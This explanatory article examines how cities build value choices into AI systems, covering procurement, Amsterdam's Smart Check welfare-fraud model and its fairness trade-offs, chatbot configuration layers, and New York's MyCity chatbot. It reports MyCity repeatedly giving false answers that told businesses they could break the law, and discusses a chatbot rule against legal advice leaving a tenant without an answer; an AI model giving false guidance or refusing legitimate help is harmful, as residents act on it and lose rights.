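# How local governments set the values in the AI systems they use

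## What a city decides when it adopts an AI system

Local governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft letters, answer residents' questions, adjust traffic signals and rank families for scarce help. Someone has to decide what each system should achieve, whom it selects, what it refuses to answer and who sees its data. These are value judgements, and they can come from a software company, a city department, an elected council or a national legislature. Sometimes nobody at the city makes them, and the product keeps its default settings.

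Suppose a city owns several thousand flats, employs one repair crew and buys a tool that ranks tenants' repair requests. Three requests are waiting. A young couple reported a broken window latch, a $40 repair, two days ago. A family reported a leaking pipe, a $300 repair, thirty days ago. An 84-year-old tenant with lung disease reported a dead boiler, a $900 repair, yesterday. If the tool puts the cheapest repairs first, the crew starts with the latch and gets to the boiler last. If it puts the oldest requests first, the crew starts with the pipe and still gets to the boiler last. If it puts the most vulnerable tenants first, the crew starts with the boiler, but the city then has to keep a record of its tenants' health. The tool can compute any of these orders correctly, so choosing between them is not a technical question.

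Suppose the tool comes set to rank by cost. That setting is a *normative default*, meaning a setting that reflects a value judgement and applies unless someone changes it. *Configuration* means changing how a system behaves through its settings, instructions, data or thresholds, without building a new model, for example by switching the tool from ranking by cost to ranking by vulnerability. A threshold is the score above which a predictive system flags a person or case. The *developer* is the company or body that trains the underlying model. The *vendor* is the company that sells the finished product to the city, which is often built on another company's model. *Procurement* is the legal process a government uses to buy goods and services.

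The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) describes a tool that the city's child-welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services, uses. The city set aside 100 housing vouchers for families who receive the agency's preventive services. Since April 2023, a model has estimated how likely each family is to apply and qualify for a homeless shelter within 12 months. The agency ranks families by this estimate and uses the list as one of several ways to find those who might need a voucher. A service provider then meets the family and assesses its housing needs. Using predicted shelter use as a stand-in for need is a reasonable choice, but a family that would crowd in with relatives rather than enter a shelter could rank low however bad its housing is.

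### Who can fix a setting

Seven groups of people can set or change a default. The table shows what each usually controls, with the repairs tool as the illustration.

| Who | What they control | In the repairs tool |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training data and built-in behavior | How well the model understands a complaint written in Spanish |
| Vendor | The product's goal, its original settings, and which settings a customer can change | Ranking by cost, and whether the city can switch it off |
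| City IT office | Accounts, security and connections to city data | Whether the tool can read health records |
| Service department | The purpose of the tool, thresholds and staff procedures | How many top-ranked jobs the crew takes each day |
| Frontline worker | What goes into the system, and whether to follow its output | Moving the boiler up the list by hand |
| Elected council | Budgets, local law and stated policy | A vote that loss of heat comes first |
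| Higher government | Laws that bind the city, and conditions on funding | A legal deadline for restoring heat |

Early choices limit later ones. A housing department cannot rank by vulnerability if the vendor built no field for it. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) describes the result as lasting dependence on vendors, whose product logic partly shapes how city services develop. The chain of contractors can also be longer than a city realizes. In Planning Magazine's *The Powerful Tool Behind Your AI Buying Decisions*, Emily Royall, who led San Antonio's work on emerging technology, describes a scenario in which a public works department hires a planning firm, which brings in another company that uses AI to grade every street. The results put the wealthiest neighborhoods first for investment. A council member asks why, but neither the department nor the planning firm built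 the model that would explain it.

Cities hold some of these controls themselves. Derby City Council in England built data-protection rules, fairness controls and escalation steps into its AI platform so that they run automatically. *AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026) describes this approach as "governance as configuration". New York's voucher tool has no vendor, so the agency that uses it also chose what it predicts. The agency uses another model to select about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 child-protection investigations a year for an extra quality review. It takes the cases with the highest predicted risk of severe harm, up to the number its reviewers can handle, so the staffing budget effectively sets the risk threshold for review.

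Settings also change after launch. In 2025 the agency retrained that model on newer cases and extended it to a category of family it had left out. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), a paper on AI in public space, treats every update as another point at which values enter the system, and proposes that cities attach decision points and a power to pause to each one.

### Mulligan and Bamberger's argument

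*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) explains how governments can make policy through such settings without anyone treating them as policy. It identifies five kinds of design decision that involve policy choices: what the system optimizes, which measurable outcome stands in for the thing officials care about, what type of model to use, which data to train it on, and how staff interact with the output. In criminal justice, for example, nobody can observe whether a released person commits another crime, so developers of risk tools use re-arrest as a stand-in, but re-arrest also depends on where and whom the police arrest.

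Such decisions function as policy because they replace judgements that officials used to make. A caseworker can weigh an unusual circumstance, whereas a fixed model applies the treatment set by its design in every case. If a system keeps learning from new data, the policy also changes over time.

Procurement rules exist to secure a good price, fair bidding, competition and innovation, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the outcome. Officials tend to see AI software as a tool for a task they already do. They often lack the skills to examine it, vendors keep the code secret, and the law may not treat the choices built into it as policy. The US Administrative Procedure Act normally requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules and take public comments, but it exempts matters of contracts and agency management.

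Mulligan and Bamberger argue that the vendor's design decisions therefore take effect as public policy without public participation, reasoned deliberation or a factual record. Their leading example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that Wisconsin courts used at sentencing to estimate the risk of reoffending. When a defendant named Loomis took his challenge to the US Supreme Court, the federal government conceded that using gender in such tools raised a serious constitutional question, but it argued against hearing the case partly because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had deliberated on the use of gender. They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both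 its algorithm and substantial detail on how it was developed.

One proposed remedy is for agencies to adopt a "policymaking mindset". An agency would draw on technical expertise, give reasons for important design choices and open those choices to the public. It would also prefer systems that let staff see and change value-laden settings. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* points out that not all technology purchases need this treatment.

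When applied to cities, the argument is weakest where it infers that the public had no say because the government bought the system. The exemption for contracts is a federal rule for federal agencies. State and local law governs a city's purchases and may require the council to vote on a large contract in an open meeting. That vote provides some public process, but a council that sees only a price and a product name has not deliberated on whether to prioritize repairs by cost or by vulnerability. Contracts can also work in the public's favor. Cary Coglianese and Erik Lampmann, in a 2021 article reviewed by the legal journal Jotwell, present government contracting as a way to make algorithms accountable, and Royall argues that a performance standard in a contract is enforceable in a way that a policy or guideline is not.

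Cities also acquire AI systems without buying them. New York's agency built its own voucher tool. The city's published entry describes the tool's purpose, data and output, but it does not record who approved shelter applications as the outcome to predict. In small governments, staff often bring in the software themselves. For *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*, Silva, Schwanke and Ruff (2026) surveyed 35 people, mostly senior staff of small Pennsylvania municipalities. More than a quarter said they used free personal accounts for work, so there was no contract to scrutinize in those cases.

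One objection is that before the city bought an AI system, a clerk could order repair requests by habit, also without a public hearing. Mulligan and Bamberger have a good reply, which is that the clerk could make an exception and a supervisor could ask for reasons. But by that reasoning, the problem is the loss of discretion more than the purchase.

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson and Dotan, 2024), based on interviews with 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities, found that decades-old purchasing laws and habits determine which AI a city buys and who holds power over it afterwards. The purchasing route a city uses can change who holds that power. But whether a city buys a system, builds it or lets staff sign up for it, the city makes policy without a policy process whenever it treats a value judgement as a technical detail.

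### Four meanings of "community values"

"Community values" can mean the opinion of the majority, the views of the people most affected, the council's stated policy or existing local law. A city that wants an AI system to reflect community values has to specify which of these it means before anyone can set the system accordingly.

In the invented city, these conflict. In a survey of all residents, most want the request that has waited longest handled first, because they consider that fair. Tenants with serious illnesses want vulnerability to count most. In its housing plan, the council promises to halve the number of open requests, which favors cheap, quick jobs. The local housing code requires the city to restore heating within 24 hours, whoever lives in the flat. The crew would fix the pipe first under the survey, the latch first under the council's plan, and the boiler first under either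 the ill tenants' view or the code. But if the dead boiler were in a healthy student's flat and someone with asthma had black mold, the ill tenants would put the mold first, while the code would still put the boiler first.

The housing code, the council's plan, majority opinion and tenant opinion do not have equal force. A setting that breaks the housing code is unlawful even if it is popular, and a state or national law may override the code. Within the law, the council can choose the setting, and it can also rewrite its plan or amend the code. The opinion of the majority or the tenants changes a setting only if someone who controls the setting asks for that opinion and acts on it. If a contract only tells a vendor to respect community values, the vendor decides what that means.

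Mulligan and Bamberger describe a real case, from a federal program, in which the majority's shopping patterns conflicted with those of the people most affected. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores that served mainly Muslim East African communities from accepting food stamps, after a computer system flagged their transactions as signs of fraud, including large purchases minutes apart and totals in even dollars. A reporter, Florangela Davila, found ordinary explanations. Women shopped in groups of two or three, families without cars bought a lot in one trip, sometimes a whole goat for the freezer, and customers ordered halal meat by the dollar instead of the pound.

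Few people would object to preventing fraud, and the law required it. The dispute was over the assumption that fraud looks the same in every community. Mulligan and Bamberger consider the choice between one model for all shoppers and separate models for groups with different habits to be a policy decision. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* warns of the same failure in cities that treat a single measure as valid for everyone, where the overall score hides harm to a smaller group.

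### How widely local governments use AI

Japan's figures are unusually complete because all 1,788 of its prefectures and municipalities answered a government survey on their use of generative AI, which produces text or images, as of the end of October 2025. The results, in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *自治体における生成AI導入状況* (2026), show that every prefecture, all 20 large "designated cities" and 45.6 percent of other municipalities were using it. The most common uses were drafting greeting speeches, summarizing minutes and preparing answers to questions that assembly members might ask. The ministry's companion survey, *自治体におけるAI・RPA活用促進* (2026), covered other kinds of AI, which 62 percent of municipalities other than the designated cities had adopted. They mostly used it to recognize speech and read text from forms, but some towns used it to match children to nursery places,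 a task much closer to the repairs example.

The Japanese figures also give a rough idea of how often local governments keep the defaults. Of the generative AI tools they had in use, on trial or planned, they reported no customization for 1,353, more than three-quarters of the total, and some for 390. Of those 390, 329 used an unchanged model that could consult local documents such as manuals and assembly records. The survey did not cover every small setting, so some of the 1,353 may have had simpler adjustments.

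In England, 95 percent of the councils that answered the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) survey were using or exploring AI. Generative AI was far more common, at 83 percent, than predictive systems, at 20 percent. Among councils using or exploring AI, 68 percent were paying outside suppliers or in the process of buying from them. Only a third of councils replied to the survey, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. Fenning reviewed 101 published case studies from UK local government and found the most in customer service, with 20, followed by social care and general office use, with 17 each. Microsoft Copilot was the most common product. Interviewees said this was because most councils already had Microsoft contracts and could easily add Copilot.

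Figures for the United States are less complete. A survey of 2,000 state and local government employees by the MissionSquare Research Institute, reported by ICMA, an association of local government managers, found that 46 percent used AI tools at work and 17 percent used them daily. In the Pennsylvania survey by Silva and colleagues, two-thirds of respondents used generative AI at least monthly, mostly for writing, summarizing and meeting notes, and most had no policy on it.

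New York City's annual report has a narrower scope. It covers only tools that help make decisions with a material effect on the public, which leaves out most routine drafting. For 2025, 19 of 58 agencies reported a total of 86 tools, up from 55 the year before, and the health department reported the most. The true number could be higher because the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. State auditors raised this reliance on self-reporting in a review covered by City & State (2026).

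## Value choices in risk scores: Amsterdam's welfare model

Predictive systems are rarer in local government than text generators, but their value choices are easier to examine because most are numbers or lists. Someone chooses which outcome to predict, which past cases to learn from, which facts about a person the model may use, which score triggers action and which measure of fairness the results must meet. Amsterdam made all of these choices itself. Its staff began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation, and tested it on real applicants in 2023. No vendor could keep a setting secret or refuse to change it, so the project shows what a city still has to decide when it controls the whole system.

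The most detailed analysis of the model is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code through a public records request. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data, returning only totals. The reruns did not exactly match the city's earlier results, but the overall pattern was the same.

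### The outcome and the training cases

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the investigation can delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that there would be fewer investigations and a larger share of them would find a real problem. The city projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and that up to 125 fewer people would face debt collection.

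Amsterdam officials knew such projects could go badly wrong. The national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". This label was broader than deliberate fraud because it covered significant errors whether or not the applicant meant to deceive anyone. Dutch law treats every failure to report required information as fraud, even when it is unintentional, as the City of Amsterdam points out in *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council drafted in 2024.

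The city could also have chosen a different kind of outcome to predict. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam on its AI systems, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. If that model made a mistake, someone would receive an unnecessary offer of help, whereas a person wrongly flagged by Smart Check could get a home visit from an investigator.

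The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly found errors more often for one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with errors.

The city also had results only for people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, a problem that more careful labeling would not have solved. More than half of the training cases carried the "investigation-worthy" label, but in practice staff flagged only about 7 percent of people. The model therefore learned to distinguish among suspicious cases but then had to screen ordinary ones. Investigating a random sample of applicants would have given the city better data, but it would also have subjected people to an investigation without any grounds.

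### Which facts the model could use

The finished model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid proxies, which are facts that look neutral but closely correlate with a sensitive characteristic. A postal code, for example, can be a proxy for ethnicity in a city where ethnic groups live in different districts.

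Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds these up. A caseworker can therefore see how much an applicant's assets or address history raised the score. Many other machine-learning models combine features in ways that nobody can easily trace. If a third address raised someone's score, people can see that it did and argue about whether it should have.

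A model can treat groups differently even when the characteristic that distinguishes them is left out. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's general guide for developers, gives the example of a school whose admissions model rejects nearly all foreign applicants. The school removes nationality from the model, but the results stay the same because postal codes carry much of the same information.

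### The Participation Council

Amsterdam's Participation Council could speak for the people whom Smart Check would score. It was a standing body of up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, and it advised the city on work and income. The Smart Check team first presented the project to the council in late 2021, explaining the model's purpose, data, features and bias analysis. Two more meetings followed.

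The council's members argued that treating age as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory, and in response the team removed it from the model. The team also cut the number of variables and took out others that could introduce bias. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, developers also took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly.

In March 2022 the council nevertheless called for an end to the project. It said about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and considered it disproportionate to process every applicant's personal data to find them. It also objected that the city was applying algorithms to residents' data without transparency or democratic control, and wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. The team could not meet these objections by deleting another variable, because the objections were about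 whether to score applicants at all. The council then stopped taking part.

The city went ahead with the plan. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, told the reporters that the council would probably never have approved it, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, confirmed that everyone had been against the plan. She said members had wanted to know whether it would help or hurt them, and three meetings had not convinced them.

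But three other reviewers approved the project: the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. The elected city council heard about it only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" and had no vote on the system.

Openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the model's development, which is fair with respect to the model's features. But neither the city's account nor the reporters' says that the Participation Council influenced the threshold or the fairness measure, and the city rejected the council's advice on the question that mattered most to the council.

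### The threshold

Smart Check scored each application and flagged those above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision.

A threshold that works on the training cases can fail on ordinary applicants. Suppose a model flags 45 percent of applications with a serious problem and 25 percent of sound ones, which is close to how Smart Check's first version treated Dutch applicants. If 500 of 1,000 applications have a problem, the model flags 225 of them correctly and 125 sound ones wrongly, so about a third of its flags are wrong. If only 70 of the 1,000 have a problem, it flags about 32 correctly and 233 wrongly, so nearly nine in ten flags are wrong. The real share of wrong flags would probably be lower, since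 ordinary applicants look less suspicious than the people in the training cases, whom staff had already picked out. But it would still be much higher than in the training cases.

With a higher threshold, the city would investigate fewer people needlessly but miss more genuine errors. No calculation can determine how many unnecessary home visits are justified to catch one error. In its handbook, the city tells developers to ask stakeholders which kind of mistake they are more willing to make.

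### Four measures of fairness

The figures Lighthouse Reports published for the first version of the model allow a comparison between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the table, "did nothing wrong" means the application did not merit investigation.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Everyone flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
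| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who did nothing wrong | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | People wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The model appeared to treat non-Dutch applicants worse as measured by its flag rate, false positive rate and false positive share. But it had a higher false discovery rate for Dutch applicants, meaning that its flags were more likely to be wrong for them. A city that wanted flags to be equally reliable for everyone would have concluded that the model disadvantaged Dutch people.

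Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measure put too much weight on the model's efficiency and too little on the model's effect on vulnerable groups.

The City of Amsterdam's handbook contains a decision tree for this choice. Developers decide whether they care about how often the model selects people from each group or how often it makes mistakes. If they care about mistakes, they ask whether they trust the labels in the data and whether the system helps people or punishes them. In a punitive system, the harm comes from wrongly flagging people, and the tree lists the false positive share (under another name), the false discovery rate and the false positive rate. The false positive share and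 the false discovery rate are the easiest to use, because the city only has to investigate the people the model flags. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people the model didn't flag did nothing wrong.

The handbook recommends looking beyond error-based measures when developers cannot trust the labels. This advice applies to Smart Check, because the city had admitted that its own labels were subjective. If staff wrongly find fault with one group's applications, a model that repeats their mistakes is scored as correct, and its false positive share looks better than it should.

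The city also had to decide how large a gap between groups it would tolerate. According to the handbook, there was no widely accepted way to set that limit, so developers had to work it out with stakeholders for each system.

### When the measures conflict

The false positive share and the false positive rate have the same numerator, and a simple equation connects them:

false positive share = false positive rate × proportion of the group who did nothing wrong

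In the published figures, about 40.3 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 53 percent of Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong. 43.88 percent of those non-Dutch applicants is 17.68 percent of all non-Dutch applicants, and 25.86 percent of those Dutch applicants is 13.7 percent of all Dutch applicants.

If the city had adjusted the model to wrongly flag 15 percent of each group, the false positive rate would have been about 37 percent for non-Dutch applicants (15 ÷ 0.403) and 28 percent for Dutch applicants (15 ÷ 0.53). Honest non-Dutch applicants would still have faced a greater risk of investigation than honest Dutch applicants. If the city had instead set the false positive rate at 30 percent for both groups, the model would have wrongly flagged about 12 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 16 percent of all Dutch applicants. When groups have different shares of honest applicants, both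 measures can be equal only if the model never wrongly flags anyone. Otherwise, the city must choose between dividing the burden of wrongful flags equally among groups and giving honest applicants equal protection.

These figures exaggerate the conflict a city would face in practice, because about half the people in them had submitted applications that merited investigation. If 97 percent of one group and 94 percent of another had done nothing wrong, wrongly flagging 15 percent of everyone in each group would produce nearly equal false positive rates of 15.5 and 16 percent.

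Popular accounts often claim that fairness measures can never agree. Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which less bias by one definition always means more by another. The mathematical result is narrower. Let the detection rate be the proportion of problem applications that the model flags. Then in any group:

false positive rate = detection rate × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × (problem applications ÷ sound applications)

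The false discovery rate determines the ratio of wrong to correct flags. So if two groups have the same detection rate and false discovery rate but different proportions of problem applications, their false positive rates must differ. A model that catches at least some problems can equalize any two of these three measures across the groups, but not all three unless the groups have the same proportion of problem applications or the model makes no wrong flags.

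A hypothetical revision of Smart Check might flag 32 percent of Dutch applicants and 24 percent of non-Dutch applicants, and be wrong about a third of the people it flags in each group. Its false positive rate would be 20 percent for both groups, and the gap between them would be smaller than in the first version on all four measures in the table. But it would catch only 27 percent of problem applications from non-Dutch people, compared with about 59 percent in the first version. For Dutch people, the detection rate would barely change, from about 44 to about 45 percent. Such a model is arithmetically possible, though Amsterdam's data might not have supported it.

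### The first test and the reweighting

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications that the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. The model did not use nationality or gender as inputs, so these differences came from other information about the applicants.

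The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's bias.

These comparisons grouped people by citizenship. A Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco counted as Dutch, so the tests could miss bias against Dutch people with a migration background. In its letter, the City of Amsterdam explains that staff do not ask welfare applicants about their religion or origin, to keep such information from influencing decisions. Not having this information also makes it harder to check whether the decisions are biased.

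To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data had the "investigation-worthy" label. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83, both groups have 50 labeled cases. For applicants without the label, the weights are swapped, so the 60 Western applicants count as about 0.83 each and the 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25, which again gives 50 per group. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, and features that stand in for nationality become less useful to the model. Amsterdam's weights followed this pattern, raising the influence of Western applicants with problems and of non-Western applicants without them.

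The reweighting either corrected an error or set a policy, depending on why the groups differed. If biased caseworkers had produced the difference, reweighting removed some of their bias. If non-Western applicants did make more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were harder for them, the city was deliberately giving up some accuracy to spread the burden of investigation. Either could be justified, but for different reasons.

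After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning saw these results as a reason to continue. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The city had not checked for bias against parents, but the model had already been more likely to flag honest full-time parents than other honest applicants, and that gap widened too.

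De Zwart had warned in a letter to city officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, and that fixing this might leave migrant women in certain postal codes worse off. Dividing people into smaller groups leaves fewer people to compare, which makes bias harder to detect.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran in spring and summer 2023, though sources disagree on the exact months. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, Openresearch.amsterdam April to August, and the Algorithm Register April to July. The city put nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

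The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. Caseworkers had wrongly flagged these same groups more often. The model increased the number of investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and it was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low, which the city could easily have changed, but found no such simple explanation for the reversed bias.

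In a more favorable account, Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account contradicts this on performance, and deserves more weight there because Lighthouse published the totals behind its conclusions.

They may be compatible on bias, because 1,600 applications is a small sample. Suppose half came from men and half from women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of about 22 percent. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If it had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, also a difference of about 22 percent, chance would be an unlikely explanation. So a 22 percent gap does not by itself prove that the model was biased against women, but it does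 show that the city could not promise that the model was unbiased. De Koning described the problem the same way, saying the team could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate.

### Stopping the project

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the pilot, arguing that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to defend an algorithm with so much bias. The council agreed with his decision in April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the project's final end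 to autumn 2024.

The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It said the total was uncertain because several existing teams had worked on the model. IJmker and some of her colleagues wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

People involved in the project disagree about what its failure means. On one view, the safeguards worked, because the city set goals in advance, tested the model on live applications, found that it missed those goals and withdrew it after a few months. Earlier Dutch systems had run for years before anyone stopped them. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, thinks trial and error is unavoidable in this work, even though some of the errors will affect people.

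De Zwart believes the city used every recommended tool on a project it should never have started. The Participation Council had reached a similar conclusion 20 months before the pilot ended, without relying on test results. IJmker worried that the many protocols had hidden political questions that the city council never settled, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias. The choice of the false positive share supports her point. This choice determined which model the city considered fair enough to use on real people, and the city made it long before the elected council knew about the project.

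The treatment of applicants remained unfair after the city stopped Smart Check, because it went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said returning to the old process was also a decision, and many of de Zwart's criticisms applied to that process too. Chen asked why governments hold AI systems to a higher standard than their employees. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the old system discriminatory.

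One reason to be stricter with the model is that its bias affects every applicant in the city, while a caseworker's affects only the applications they handle. This justifies testing the model first, but it doesn't excuse leaving a known human bias unaddressed. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias in the human process. In its 2024 letter to the council, the city described a plan to add random checks to the ones staff start on suspicion, to see whether bias affects whom they investigate. The random checks would also provide results for people nobody had suspected, which Smart Check's training data lacked.

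## Value choices in chatbots and writing assistants

Several organizations can each build value judgements into a city's chatbot or writing assistant before a resident types a question. These tools use a large language model, which produces text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. One organization trains the model, another writes instructions for it in ordinary language, and the city may choose which documents it draws on. All of these choices influence the model's predictions, so city staff can't point to a single number, as Amsterdam's staff could for whom Smart Check flagged.

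### The layers of a chatbot

A developer trains the model on a large amount of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and decline certain requests. Some developers publish descriptions of the behavior they are aiming for, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents mostly set out general principles, so a city cannot tell from them how the model will handle a question about local housing law. Developers also have usage policies, which limit what customers may do with the model. For example, a policy might forbid customers from offering legal advice unless a qualified professional takes part.

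The vendor adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's question. A system prompt might tell the model to discuss only city services, keep answers short and avoid politics. Training makes the model give these instructions extra weight, but it still processes them as text along with the question, so it may not always follow them as a payroll program follows a coded spending limit.

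When a resident asks a question, many chatbots also use a search program that picks a few relevant passages from a document collection and adds them to the text the model reads. Whoever maintains the collection decides which laws and policies the model can draw on. Content filters are separate programs that check questions and answers and block some, for example because they mention violence. A filter that is too strict could block a resident's request for help with a violent partner.

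The city can add its own instructions on topics, tone and languages. It can also write rules for when the chatbot should hand a resident over to a member of staff.

| Layer | Who can change it | Who can see it | When the developer updates the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Developer | Developer; outsiders see only what it publishes | Changes with the model |
| Usage policy | Developer | Anyone | Can stay the same or change separately |
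| Vendor's system prompt | Vendor | Vendor, and the city if the vendor agrees | Wording stays, but the new model may follow it differently |
| Retrieved documents | City or vendor | City staff, and residents if answers include links | Documents stay, but the new model may use them differently |
| Content filters | Cloud provider or vendor, and the city if the product allows it | Whoever has administrator access | Often run separately, so may not change |
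| City's instructions and hand-over rules | City | City staff, and the public if the city publishes them | Wording stays, but the new model may follow it differently |

An update to the model can change a chatbot's answers even if nobody at the city changes a setting. The new model might take an instruction to be brief more literally and leave out the exception to a rule. City staff would notice only if they asked the same test questions before and after the update. The contract determines whether the city gets advance notice or can keep the old model for a while. A city that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep one version indefinitely, but it then misses later improvements.

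### One question, six answers

A tenant in New York City might ask a municipal chatbot whether a landlord may refuse a housing voucher, a government subsidy that pays part of the rent. City law forbids landlords from rejecting tenants because of their source of income, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The chatbot's answer could change with its settings.

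| Settings | What the tenant learns |
|---|---|
| No documents, so the model relies on its training | Landlords may refuse vouchers, which is true in some other places |
| The chatbot retrieves the city's law | The landlord may not refuse, unless the exception applies |
| The law, plus "do not give legal advice" | The chatbot cannot help with legal questions |
| The law, plus "explain the law, but do not judge individual cases" | The law forbids refusal, but the chatbot cannot say whether this landlord broke it |
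| The law, plus a rule to refuse anything except business questions | The question is outside the chatbot's scope |
| The law, plus a rule to hand over possible discrimination cases | The landlord may not refuse, and here is how to reach someone who can help |

Only the answer without documents is false. The other five are compatible with the law, so the city has to choose among them. A city lawyer may prefer the ban on legal advice because the city could face complaints over a wrong answer. But a tenant who gets no answer may believe the landlord and lose the flat. Letting the chatbot explain the law would help that tenant more, at somewhat greater risk to the city. If the city writes no instruction on legal advice, the chatbot follows the vendor's or developer's default.

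The order of the information is also a choice. A chatbot might give a landlord and a tenant the same facts, but begin with the exception for small buildings when answering the landlord and with how to complain when answering the tenant.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City opened its MyCity chatbot to business owners in autumn 2023, promising "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of the city's web pages for businesses. In March 2024 the nonprofit newsroom The Markup published an investigation of the chatbot, reprinted as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026). The technology company Nuvalence worked on the chatbot with the city's Department of Small Business Services. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, but Microsoft declined to answer questions about its role.

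Reporters asked the chatbot whether buildings had to accept vouchers from Section 8, the federal rent subsidy program. One reporter once got the correct answer, but when ten staff members separately asked the same question, the chatbot incorrectly answered "no" every time. A chatbot that was wrong half the time would give ten wrong answers in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this one was probably wrong much more than half the time at that point.

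The chatbot also wrongly answered that restaurants could refuse cash, which the city council had banned in 2020, and that employers could take their workers' tips. Rosalind Black, housing director at the nonprofit Legal Services NYC, tested it herself and got the false answer that landlords could lock tenants out. The reporters found similar errors in other languages.

Quartz pointed out that the correct rule on vouchers was on the city's own website, on a page explaining that discrimination by lawful source of income had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. That page may have been missing from the chatbot's collection, the search program may have failed to find it, or the model may not have used it. The city could add a missing page itself, but it might need the vendor to repair the search, and a different model if the page was found but not used. The chatbot also got a recent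 law wrong. When Entrepreneur asked whether businesses had to post prices that included any credit card surcharge, the chatbot answered no, although a law requiring this had taken effect that February.

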